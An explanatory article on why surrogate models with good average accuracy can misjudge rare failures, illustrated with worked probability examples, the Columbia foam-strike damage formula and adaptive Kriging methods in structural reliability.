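# Learned surrogates in place of ground truth in safety judgments

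## What a surrogate is and why average accuracy says little about rare failures

A surrogate is a fast model used in place of a slow, expensive or dangerous test. Engineers and AI developers fit it to a limited number of results from the real test, then use it on new cases. Structural engineers have done this for decades. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) describes "surrogate model" as the modern name for what engineers used to call a response surface. Engineers also use the terms "metamodel" and "emulator". A detailed simulation of a structure may take hours for a single combination of loads and material strengths, while a surrogate can process a million combinations in seconds, according to *Surrogate models and active learning for reliability analysis* (Sudret, Moustapha and Marelli, 2021).

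AI developers make the same substitution. A company that trains a chatbot cannot ask people to grade millions of answers, so it trains a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. A company that builds self-driving cars wants to learn about crashes without causing real ones, so it tests its software in a simulator, parts of which may also be networks trained on recorded traffic.

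Developers usually check a surrogate by its average error. They set aside some ordinary cases, compare the surrogate's output with the real result on each, and report a single figure such as the root-mean-square error or the share of variance explained. But safety judgments often depend on how often a rare failure happens. Sudret and colleagues put the probabilities of interest in structural work between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million. A surrogate with a very small average error can still be wrong about such a probability by any factor.

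### Terms

The ground truth is the answer that the surrogate stands in for, which can come from a physical test, a full simulation, a human judgment or a real outcome. In engineering, it usually comes from a full simulation, called the full model, which engineers treat as the truth even though it has its own errors.

The failure function g, which engineers call the limit-state function, takes the inputs of a case and returns a number that is negative when the system fails. The failure boundary is the set of inputs where g equals zero, which separates success from failure. The failure probability, p = P(g < 0), is the chance that an input drawn from the conditions of use makes the system fail.

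| | Roof truss | Chatbot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | A formula that engineers fit to a few hundred simulations | A reward model | A simulator that learned from recorded traffic |
| Ground truth | The full simulation | A careful reader's rating | What happens on the road |
| g | Permitted sag minus actual sag | Reader's rating minus the lowest acceptable rating | Closest distance to another car minus half a metre |
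| Failure boundary | Sag exactly at the limit | An answer that only just passes | A pass at exactly half a metre |
| Failure probability | Chance that loads and materials combine to exceed the limit | Share of prompts that get an unacceptable answer | Share of trips with a closer pass |

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The direct way to estimate a failure probability p is Monte Carlo simulation. An analyst draws N inputs at random from the conditions of use, runs the ground truth on each, counts the failures and divides by N. The estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by p, is close to 1/√(Np) when p is small. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) gives 10% as the largest relative error that engineers commonly accept. Reaching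 it takes about 100/p runs, enough to produce about a hundred failures. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that means a million runs, which would take one computer nineteen years at ten minutes a run.

An analyst who stops much earlier will probably see no failures and report a probability of exactly zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out this weakness of the method. Zero failures in n trials rules out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3/n. If the true probability is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3.

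Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. Its designers calculated beforehand that if none of them had a liver event, the study would show only that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, notes that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for events.

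A surrogate takes so little compute that an analyst can run it a hundred million times, but extra runs reduce only the sampling error. They bring the estimate closer to the surrogate's own failure probability without reducing the gap between that probability and the real one. The 3/n rule has the same limit, because it bounds the failure rate of whatever the analyst ran, which here is the surrogate.

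### A worked example

Suppose a system has one uncertain input x, such as a load in standardised units, which follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The system fails when x exceeds 3.5, so g = 3.5 − x, and the failure probability is 2.3 in 10,000. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 430,000 runs to estimate that probability to within 10%.

Now suppose that a surrogate overstates g by 0.3 everywhere. On the surrogate, failure requires x to exceed 3.8, and the estimate falls to 0.72 in 10,000, too low by a factor of 3.2. How much damage the error does depends on how rare the failure is:

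| Failure when x exceeds | True probability | Estimate with 0.3 added to g | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 9.7% | 1.6 |
| 3.5 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 0.72 in 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 0.58 in 10 million | about 5 |

The average error is 0.3 in every row. The tail of the bell curve falls more steeply further out, and a constant error δ at threshold t divides the probability by at least e^(tδ).

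A surrogate can have a much smaller average error than this and still miss every failure. Suppose it matches g exactly for every x up to 3.5 and stays just above zero beyond that point, where the true g is negative. Its error in the tail is x − 3.5, so its mean-square error is the integral of (x − 3.5)² times the normal density from 3.5 upwards, or 0.000028. The root-mean-square error is about 0.005, and since g has a variance of 1, the surrogate explains 99.997% of that variance. But the surrogate is never negative, so an analyst who samples it will find no failures, however long the run. The surrogate with the constant error has a root-mean-square error more than fifty times as large, yet its estimate of the failure probability was within a factor of 3.2 of the true value.

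Ordinary testing would probably not expose the fault. A test set of 1,000 random inputs has a 79% chance of containing no value above 3.5, in which case the measured error is exactly zero. If the analyst then ran the surrogate ten million times, saw no failures, and applied the 3/n rule, they would conclude that the failure probability is below 3 in 10 million, when it is actually nearly 800 times that bound.

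### Why error gathers where the failures are

That surrogate is contrived, but real ones tend to have the same fault. Scarce data and smoothing both make errors larger in the rare region. Even small errors there also have a large effect on a failure count because of the way the count uses g.

Scarce data is the most familiar problem. Training inputs are usually drawn from the conditions of use, which puts most of them near the most common values. *A sampling method based on highest density regions* (Minini and Wasem, 2025) compares this with spreading the training points evenly over a region that holds 99% of the probability. One test case was a truss with ten uncertain inputs and a failure probability of about 1.5 in 1,000. With 250 training runs, the usual design had the smaller relative mean-square error, 0.0022 against 0.0034. But its estimate of the reliability index, which is the failure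 probability converted to a number of standard deviations, was off by more than 10%, compared with about 1.8% for the even design. At this failure probability, a 10% error in the index changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 2.5.

Much of the gap comes from where the training points fall. Only 0.12% of inputs from the usual design fell in the failure region, so a typical training set of 250 contained no failures. The even design put 1.48% there, or three or four points. Coverage of that region cannot be the only cause, though, because for a strip foundation the even design put practically no points there and still gave better reliability estimates. Minini and Wasem attribute this to better extrapolation. For a retaining wall, the even design did somewhat worse than the usual design, and both were typically off by 4% to 7%.

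Smoothing is a separate problem that more data of the same kind will not fix. A model that minimises squared error learns the average outcome for a given input, and averages are less extreme than outcomes. In the worked example, suppose that x is the sum of two independent parts, and that the surrogate receives only the part that carries 90% of the variance. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then that part itself, which exceeds 3.5 only 1.1 times in 10,000, half the true rate. Even a perfectly fitted surrogate would therefore undercount failures by half.

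Weather forecasting shows this effect on a large scale. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and replace simulations of atmospheric physics. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges. But when a place broke its local record for heat, cold or wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every range. The more the weather exceeded the old record, the larger the AI models' errors were, as though a "soft" cap limited their forecasts.

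*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2022 the AI model Aurora gave the most accurate temperature forecasts beyond the first day, but it predicted only 38% as many heat records as occurred and missed 73% of those that occurred. HRES predicted 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of its predicted records were false alarms. Which model scores better on extremes therefore depends on how heavily the chosen score penalises misses and false alarms.

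There is also good evidence that these results don't reflect a general limit of learned models. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note that even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low when judged only on events that turned out extreme, and increasingly so for larger extremes. They then tested four AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes. All four scored better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, at every lead time from two to ten days, when reanalysis data (a reconstruction of past weather) served as the truth. More than half of the gain on two-day forecasts of heat records came from cases where no record was broken, so part of the improvement was a lower false-alarm rate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar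 advantage for heat. The flattening therefore seems to be a property of models that give one best guess, and developers can avoid much of it by training a model to predict the spread as well.

The last effect arises because a count of failures uses only the sign of g. An error of 5 deep in the safe region doesn't change the count, while an error of 0.01 at the boundary can make a failure count as a success. Sudret and colleagues say that for a good estimate, the surrogate must have the same sign as the true g at almost all sampled inputs. The contrived surrogate above has the right sign at 99.98% of inputs but misses every failure, so when failures are rare, the share of wrong signs has to be judged relative to p.

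Their example has two normally distributed inputs and a curved failure boundary, and the true failure probability is 1.07 in 10,000. A Kriging surrogate, which gives an uncertainty with each prediction, estimated 4.43 in 10,000. The bounds calculated from those uncertainties ran from 0.08 to 552 in 10,000, which in this case was at least wide enough to warn that the estimate was unreliable.

Average error weights each input by how often it occurs, regardless of how close it is to the failure boundary. Minini and Wasem give this as the reason why the truss surrogate with the better average had the worse reliability estimate. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (Li and Stinis, 2015) cites a proof that sampling a surrogate can give a wrong failure probability however accurate the surrogate is.

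### Reaching the rare region by chance or by search

So far, x has varied by chance, as wind loads, steel strengths and the behaviour of other drivers do. Their distributions do not depend on the surrogate. If the surrogate is wrong in a region that occurs 2.3 times in 10,000, its user encounters the error at that rate. The rate may be unknown, but it stays fixed, and a random sample of real trials remains a valid check on it.

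Optimisation can make this rare failure common. Suppose a developer wants a large x because the true score rises with x up to 3.5. Beyond that point the true score collapses, but the surrogate's score keeps rising. The developer draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. The chance that it lies beyond 3.5 is still 2.3 in 10,000 with one candidate, but 21% with 1,000 candidates and 90% with 10,000. The surrogate and its average error over random inputs are the same in all three cases, but a larger search is more likely to select an input that the surrogate scores too high.

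Training a language model to maximise a reward model's score is a search of this kind. If the reward model's accuracy was measured before this training, it applies to answers that the trained model may no longer give, so developers have to collect new human judgments as the model's outputs change.

A search can also be deliberate and useful. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for plausible storms that nobody has yet observed, for uses such as emergency planning and insurance. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used gradient descent through a differentiable weather model to find small changes to the initial conditions that would make it worse. The resulting storm had a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar storms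 for four other Atlantic hurricanes. The model does not resolve the core of a hurricane, which they call a major weakness, and they do not know how much this matters. An optimiser that looks for extreme storms in such a model may find real hazards or errors in the model, and the model's output alone is not enough to tell which.

### When average accuracy is enough

For common events, average accuracy is often a fair guide. When the system fails at x above 1, a surrogate that overstates g by 0.03 lowers the estimate by only about 5%. A test set of 1,000 random inputs will contain about 160 failures, so the average error reflects many points from the failure region. Average accuracy is also a good guide when the quantity being estimated is itself an average over all conditions. Minini and Wasem used their surrogates to calculate sensitivity indices, which divide the variation in the output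 among the inputs. For two of their three types of surrogate, more than 80% of the fits matched the reference values to within numerical noise, however the training points were placed. Fewer than 40% of the same fits matched the reference failure probability that closely.

Rarity alone does not rule out a surrogate. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) notes that keeping a surrogate accurate everywhere may take many runs of the full model. But the surrogate only has to be accurate near the failure boundary. Sudret and colleagues compared 41 methods of estimating failure probabilities on 20 problems. Most of the methods used surrogates and chose further full-model runs along the way. They concluded that there is "no drawback" in using surrogates compared with a direct solution. That conclusion applies to surrogates built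 from well-placed runs, and it gives little support to a surrogate known only to have a low average error.

A surrogate can rank designs correctly despite substantial error if the designs differ widely. Suppose one design fails when x exceeds 3 and another when x exceeds 4. Their failure probabilities are 13.5 and 0.32 in 10,000, which differ by a factor of more than 40. If the surrogate overstates g by 0.3 for the weaker design and understates it by 0.3 for the stronger one, the estimates are 4.8 and 1.1 in 10,000, still in the right order. For designs that fail at 3.5 and 3.6, the same errors could easily reverse the order. This assumes that the error stays near 0.3 at each design's own failure boundary. A surrogate whose output never goes below zero would give every design a failure probability of zero, so it could not rank them.

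## The Columbia foam strike: a damage formula used beyond its test data

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA staff noticed the strike on film the next day, so engineers had to judge the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. No camera had a clear view of the impact. The engineers used a surrogate called Crater, a formula fitted to impact tests with small projectiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) estimates that the foam was 400 times as large as anything in those tests.

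Surrogates tend to go wrong where training data are scarce. For debris of this size, Crater had no data at all.

### What Crater calculated

Light, fragile tiles covering the shuttle's underside protected its aluminium frame from the heat of re-entry. The front edges of the wings got hotter, so they had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a stiff, brittle composite.

Crater estimated how deep a piece of debris would dig into a tile. It started as an equation that engineers wrote in 1966, during the Apollo programme, for the pits that micrometeoroids make. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles:

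h = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_f^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ_t^(1/6))

Here h is the depth of the damage, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρ_f is its density. V is the part of the projectile's velocity at right angles to the surface, and V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρ_t are the tile's compressive strength and density, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant. The failure function g is the tile's thickness minus h, which is negative when the debris goes all the way through the tile.

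If every dimension of the projectile grows by some factor, the predicted depth h grows by the same factor. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as large in each direction, so Crater predicts a hole about 7.4 times as deep. The equation applies this rule at any size, whether or not real tiles follow it.

The tests behind Crater used ice in 1978 and foam in 1979 and 1999. The largest projectile was 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), and the targets were single tiles, although the shuttle's tiles sit side by side. Nobody tested larger projectiles because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle. Engineers normally used Crater on launch day to check whether ice on the tank was a threat.

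| | Tests or stated limits | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Velocity | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's diameter was three times the equation's stated limit, but the other inputs (density, velocity and proportions) were within range. An engineer who checked the inputs one by one would have seen only one warning, and a milder one than if they had compared volumes.

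Structural codes such as Dyna, which calculate how materials deform during an impact, could handle larger projectiles. Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because checking their results against tests would have taken a long time.

### Two alarming results

Over the weekend after the launch, a Boeing engineer ran Crater with two estimates of the foam's size. The larger was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The engineer had formal training in Crater but had used it only twice before, and had doubts about using it here. The engineer did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts, who worked at another site.

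Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself. If this was right, hot gas could reach the aluminium and burn through it. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, expected less damage for two reasons. In the calibration tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so engineers regarded it as "conservative". The equation also left out the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. The team concluded that the foam would not get through that layer.

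For the leading edge, the team used a separate 1984 formula, similar to Crater, that was meant to help designers choose the thickness of the RCC panels. Engineers had checked it by firing ice cylinders, 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long, at RCC. For Columbia, it indicated that debris would penetrate the RCC at any angle above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths included one scenario in which it hit the leading edge at 21 degrees, which was steep enough for the formula to predict a hole.

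The team discounted this prediction too. Foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, the angle in that scenario. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody did any other analysis of damage to the RCC.

The density argument had some merit. Foam is about one twenty-fourth as dense as ice, so with Crater's exponent of 0.27 it would dig a little less than half as deep as ice of the same size and speed. But the piece that hit Columbia weighed about 1.67 pounds (0.76 kg), more than 20 times as much as one of the ice cylinders, and nobody had measured what such a large, soft object would do to RCC. Melis, Pereira and colleagues, in *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort* (2006), write that little was known at the time about how this foam or RCC behaved in an impact.

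On 24 January the team presented its results to the manager of the engineering support room and stressed that it had used Crater far outside the range of its test data. An hour later he gave the mission's managers a short spoken summary. He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but not about Crater. The managers came away thinking that some tiles might need replacing after landing.

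### The inference that failed

The team assumed that Crater overpredicts damage in general, but the tests had shown this only for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says Crater's precision is "unknown" outside the validated limits, and that includes whether it predicts too much damage or too little.

A made-up example shows how a formula can overestimate damage in every test but underestimate it for a larger projectile. Let s be the width of a projectile, with s = 1 for the largest one tested. Suppose the formula predicts a depth of s, while the real depth is 0.5 × s^1.5. At s = 1 the prediction is twice the real depth, and the ratio is greater for smaller projectiles. The predicted and real depths are equal at s = 4, and beyond that the formula predicts too little. At s = 7.4, which corresponds to about 400 times the volume, it predicts 7.4 when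 the real depth is about 10. More tests with small projectiles would not reveal this error, and would make engineers more confident that the formula is conservative at every size.

A physical reason to expect a change of this kind in the leading edge is that a small piece of ice loads one spot on a panel, while a large block of foam can load the whole panel, its ribs and its neighbours. When investigators later fired large blocks at a mock-up of the wing, they recorded high stresses across three adjacent panels.

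Managers also relied on experience, since foam had hit shuttles many times without causing a disaster. Investigators later counted six earlier flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank, a ramp near one of the struts that held the shuttle. At 95% confidence, six flights without a disaster rule out only a disaster probability above 39% per flight. The evidence is weaker still, because on one of the six the foam hit a booster rather than the shuttle.

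### The foam tests of 2003

After the accident, investigators used a gas gun at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas to fire large blocks of foam at shuttle parts, starting with a landing-gear door covered in tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an appendix written by the institute, lists five shots at 717 to 827 feet per second and at angles of 5 to 13 degrees. Two did no damage, and the other three left small gouges that started at tile edges.

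The institute's own model explains why. In it, foam starts to crush a tile only when the part of its velocity perpendicular to the surface exceeds 224 feet per second, whatever the size of the piece. Foam moving at 775 feet per second would have to hit at about 17 degrees to exceed that threshold, but it would have hit the tiles on the landing-gear door at about 5. At the first estimate of the foam's spin, 30 turns a second, the spin could have pushed an 8-degree impact over the threshold, but at the later estimate of 18, the same impact would have fallen slightly short. The team was therefore probably right that the tiles would survive, even though it had no tests to support its reasoning.

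The damage assessment was wrong about the leading edge. Investigators tested their first RCC panel, a panel 6 that had flown 30 missions on the shuttle Discovery, with foam at 768 feet per second. The foam made a 5.5-inch crack, which would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. On 7 July 2003 they fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel 8 that had flown 26 missions on Atlantis. Panel 8 was the most likely site of the strike on Columbia. At 777 feet per second (about 530 miles per hour), the foam made a hole of roughly 16 by 17 inches and left cracks up to 11 inches long.

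The damage surprised the testers, according to the journalist Graham Warwick. At a Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) briefing four days later, board member Scott Hubbard said the stress where the hole formed had exceeded the material's original design values by 50% or more. He said even a brand-new panel would have broken.

One shot cannot show exactly where the threshold lay. The investigators chose an aiming point that would put a high load on the panel and set the impact angle at 25.1 degrees, including three degrees to allow for spin. That angle is above the 21 degrees the team had considered safe. But the panel is curved, and the institute put the average angle over the whole contact area at 17.5 degrees. Both figures are above 15 degrees, so the ice formula's original warning was correct for this shot.

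The difference between the two panels also shows how hard RCC damage is to predict. The foam and its speed were nearly the same in both cases, but the panel, the point of impact and the orientation of the block differed. The foam cracked one panel and made a large hole in the other.

Smaller tests could have cast doubt on the belief that foam was harmless to RCC. Melis and colleagues describe firing foam cylinders 1.25 inches wide at four narrow RCC strips. One strip survived at 397 feet per second, two partly fractured at 555 and 600, and one broke in two at 695. A strip is weaker than a full panel, so these results are only weak evidence about Columbia's wing, but they show that light foam can break RCC.

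### The formula's share of the blame

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put much of the blame on managers. Engineers and other staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA asked the military to prepare to take them, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Managers wanted the engineers to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, but the engineers could not prove the need without a reliable damage estimate, which required the pictures.

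Pictures could have mattered. Hubbard said that an astronaut on a spacewalk would easily have seen a hole as large as the one in panel 8. In a study for the board, NASA judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had known about the damage before the seventh day of the flight. The team did not present its results until the ninth day. On the seventh, a deputy manager had advised waiting for them before asking for pictures. By a week later, managers had concluded that the strike was not a safety issue, although the analysis should have led them to check for damage directly. A senior NASA official therefore accepted a military offer of pictures only as a low priority, and nobody took any.

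It would be unfair to blame this on Crater's output, because both formulas gave alarming results. Anyone who had accepted those results would have had strong grounds to ask for pictures. For the tiles, it would probably have been a false alarm, but taking the pictures would have used only some of the crew's time for experiments and some military resources.

The surrogate still had faults. Crater gave a single depth with no range of uncertainty, even for debris far larger than its test pieces, and it left out the tile's strongest layer. Its tendency to overpredict was useful on launch day, when a false alarm meant only a delay, but in orbit it gave engineers a reason to dismiss a warning. The users erred in assuming that Crater would also overpredict for much larger debris, and in not giving managers a range of possible damage. The board notes that methods for producing such a range were readily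 available and in routine use.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat protection. NASA had kept relying on Crater after the accident, and one of its engineering groups wanted to use the foam tests to validate the formula. The board recommended physics-based models instead. One such model was fairly accurate for panel 8, predicting a maximum stress of about 30,000 pounds per square inch when the sensors measured 26,000.

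NASA continued to use fast surrogates. *Foam-on-Tile Damage Model* describes a later tool that takes the type, mass, velocity and angle of the foam, and the type and age of the tile, and calculates the size and shape of any damage in less than a second. It covers three types of foam. The board also recommended that NASA set thresholds at which estimated damage would trigger action, such as an inspection of the wing in orbit.

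## Structural reliability: choosing where to run the full model

Crater's users could not test the formula on a large block of foam while the shuttle was in orbit. Engineers who design a bridge or an aircraft part can usually run their full model on any combination of inputs, but they often have enough computing time for only a few dozen or a few hundred runs. The most useful runs are near the failure boundary, and nobody knows beforehand where it is.

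In active learning, the analyst fits a surrogate to a few runs of the full model, uses it to choose the next run, refits it and repeats. The best-known method of this kind is AK-MCS (Echard, Gayton and Lemaire, 2011), which combines Monte Carlo simulation with a type of surrogate called Kriging.

### Kriging

Kriging, also called Gaussian-process regression, comes from geostatistics. For any new input, it predicts g and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. It treats g as a constant average plus a random deviation, and assumes that deviations at nearby inputs are similar. In the usual version, the deviations at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−θd²), with a separate θ for each input variable. The software estimates the average, the typical size of the deviations and each θ by finding the values that make the results of the runs most likely.

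The formulas are short when there is only one run. Suppose that g has average m and standard deviation s, and that the full model returned y at one input. At another input, whose correlation with the first is r:

prediction = m + r(y − m)

standard deviation = s√(1 − r²)

With more runs, the prediction is a weighted combination of all the results. At an input the full model has already processed, r is 1, so the prediction equals the known result and the standard deviation is zero. At an input far from all the runs, r is close to 0, and the prediction is close to the average.

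The table shows an example with m = 4, s = 1.5 and a single run that returned y = 1. U is the size of the prediction divided by its standard deviation.

| Correlation with the run | Prediction of g | Standard deviation | U | Chance that the sign is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the run itself) | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.47 | 2.46 | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.78 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.92 | 2.7% |
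| 0 (far away) | 4 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 0.4% |

### How AK-MCS works

Huang, El Hami and Radi (2016), in *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods*, set out the procedure in nine steps, which reduce to seven:

1. Draw a large pool of inputs, often a million, at random from the conditions of use.
2. Pick a few of them at random and run the full model on each.
3. Fit a Kriging surrogate to the results.
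4. Predict g for the whole pool. The share of negative predictions is the current estimate of the failure probability.
5. Calculate U for every input in the pool.
6. If the smallest U is below 2, run the full model on that input, add the result to the data and go back to step 3.
7. When every U is at least 2, check the sampling error of the estimate. If it is above 5%, add more inputs to the pool and go back to step 4.

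As Sudret explains, U is small where the prediction is close to zero, where its standard deviation is large, or both. Calculating U takes no new runs of the full model. In the table, the input with a correlation of 0.8 has the smallest U, so AK-MCS would run the full model on that input.

The threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution. If the true g is normally distributed around the prediction with the stated standard deviation, the probability that g and the prediction have opposite signs is Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At U = 2 this is 2.3%, a figure that is only as accurate as the surrogate's uncertainty estimate.

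The threshold limits the chance of error at each input, not the error in the estimated failure probability. If U were exactly 2 for the whole pool, about 2.3% of the predicted signs would be wrong. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that would be about 230 times the number of failures. In practice, most inputs have a much larger U by the time the smallest reaches 2. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) describes the rule as extremely conservative because it leads to unnecessary runs of the full model.

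Newer stopping rules estimate the error in the failure probability itself. They can do this by summing Φ(−U) over the pool, which gives the expected number of wrong signs, and dividing by the number of predicted failures. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (Li, Geng and Chen, 2023) reports that, on a strongly curved problem with a failure probability of 4.7 in 1,000, AK-MCS needed an average of 59 runs with the original rule and 45 with an error-based one. Both estimates were within 0.05% of the Monte Carlo value.

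When failures are very rare, the pool must be so large that it is slow to process. For a failure probability p, a sampling error of 5% requires a pool of about 400/p inputs, or 4 million when p is 1 in 10,000. On a problem with a failure probability of 5.8 in 100,000, Li and colleagues found that AK-MCS needed only 42 full-model runs but about 500 million surrogate predictions, which took nearly two hours. They replaced the pool with a particle swarm, an optimiser that searches the input space directly. The swarm method took 15 seconds and 31 full-model runs, and its average error was 0.14%, compared with 0.23% for AK-MCS.

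### Accuracy on test problems

The four-branch problem is a standard test with two normally distributed inputs and four components. The system fails if any component fails, so failure regions lie in four directions around a safe centre. The failure probability is about 4.4 in 1,000. AK-MCS came within 0.65% of the Monte Carlo value with 126 full-model runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 22,500 runs for an error of 10%.

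Huang and colleagues tested AK-MCS on a problem with a cubic failure function and a failure probability of 5.7 in 1,000. Over 20 repetitions, it ran the full model an average of 21 times, and its average error was 0.90%. Sampling the full model a million times gave an average error of 0.84%, so the surrogate added very little to the sampling error.

The broadest evidence is the 2021 benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues, the source of the "no drawback" conclusion about surrogates. It covered 20 problems with 2 to 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 3 in 100 to 1 in 10 million. It tested 39 strategies, each combining a surrogate, a sampling method, a rule for choosing the next run and a stopping rule, plus two methods that sampled the full model directly. Nearly every analysis was done 15 times, for a total of about 12,300 analyses.

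Besides Kriging, the benchmark included polynomial surrogates and PC-Kriging, which replaces Kriging's constant average with a polynomial. Polynomials have no built-in standard deviation, so the analysts refitted them to resampled sets of runs (a bootstrap) and counted how often the predicted sign changed. They also compared two stopping rules, alone and together. The "bounds" rule calculates the reliability index once with every prediction moved up two standard deviations and once with every prediction moved down two, and stops when the two values are nearly equal. The "stability" rule stops when new runs barely change the index.

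No strategy was best on every problem. With nothing known about the problem, Moustapha and colleagues recommend PC-Kriging, U, the bounds rule (alone or with the stability rule) and a sampling method called subset simulation. Their advice changes somewhat with the type of problem, although they recommend subset simulation in every case:

| Problem | Surrogate | Choice of next run | Stopping rule |
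|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 inputs | PC-Kriging | U | Bounds, or both |
| 20 to 100 inputs | Polynomial | Bootstrap | Bounds or both for accuracy, stability to save runs |
| Failure probability above 2.3 in 10,000 | Polynomial or PC-Kriging | Bootstrap or U | Bounds, or both |
| Failure probability below 2.3 in 10,000 | PC-Kriging | U | Bounds |

Ordinary Kriging, the most common choice in the literature, did poorly on problems with many inputs. All methods tended to do worse when failures were extremely rare.

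For most problems, the median error in the reliability index across strategies was below 1%. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a 1% error in the index changes the probability by about 15%, and a 5% error changes it by a factor of about two. The benchmark's ranking of strategies by number of runs allowed errors of up to 5% in the index.

One of the hardest problems had four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 7.8 in 10 million. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed at least a billion samples. The benchmark's version of importance sampling, which draws most of its inputs near a single likely failure point, could not cover all four regions. Moustapha and colleagues then ran the sampling methods on the full models of all 20 problems, without surrogates. Monte Carlo missed their 1% accuracy target on three problems and importance sampling on four. They concluded that surrogates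 were never the main cause of failure.

That conclusion is about typical performance. A strategy that misses a failure region in one run out of 20 can still have a very low median error, but an engineer who analyses a structure only once may get the run that misses it.

### Subset simulation and the bias that remains

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The analyst draws a sample of inputs, perhaps 1,000, and keeps the 10% closest to failure, meaning those with the lowest g. The highest g among these becomes the threshold. Starting from the kept inputs, a Markov chain generates a new sample by making small random changes and rejecting any that raise g above the threshold. The analyst again keeps the lowest 10%, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero. The failure probability is the product of the shares kept at each level, so four levels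 of 10% give 1 in 10,000. This takes about 4,000 runs of the full model instead of a million, but the sampling error is larger.

With a surrogate, each level can have far more samples (100,000 in the benchmark). But the surrogate's predictions also determine which changes the Markov chain accepts, so its errors affect where the next level's samples come from.

*Mitigating Surrogate Model Bias in Kriging Accelerated Subset Simulation* (Braun, Kotitschke and Holzapfel, 2024) found that using a kriging surrogate in subset simulation can cause significant bias, even when active learning refines the surrogate at every level. This is probably because the chain moves to inputs that were not in the sample when the surrogate was refined. If the surrogate wrongly rejects inputs in part of the failure region, later levels contain too few samples from that part. Errors also multiply across levels, so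 if the share of samples that pass is 10% too low at each of four levels, the final probability is 34% too low.

They address this by continuing to refine the surrogate with further full-model runs while the chain is running. This reduced the error significantly in several numerical examples. It requires extra runs, but the bias would otherwise be hard to notice, because drawing more samples from the same surrogate does not remove it.

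### Failure regions that no run has reached

AK-MCS uses the surrogate's standard deviation to identify where the surrogate might be wrong. That standard deviation depends on s and θ, which the software estimates from the same few runs. If g changes gradually near those runs but drops sharply elsewhere, the estimates reflect only the gradual change.

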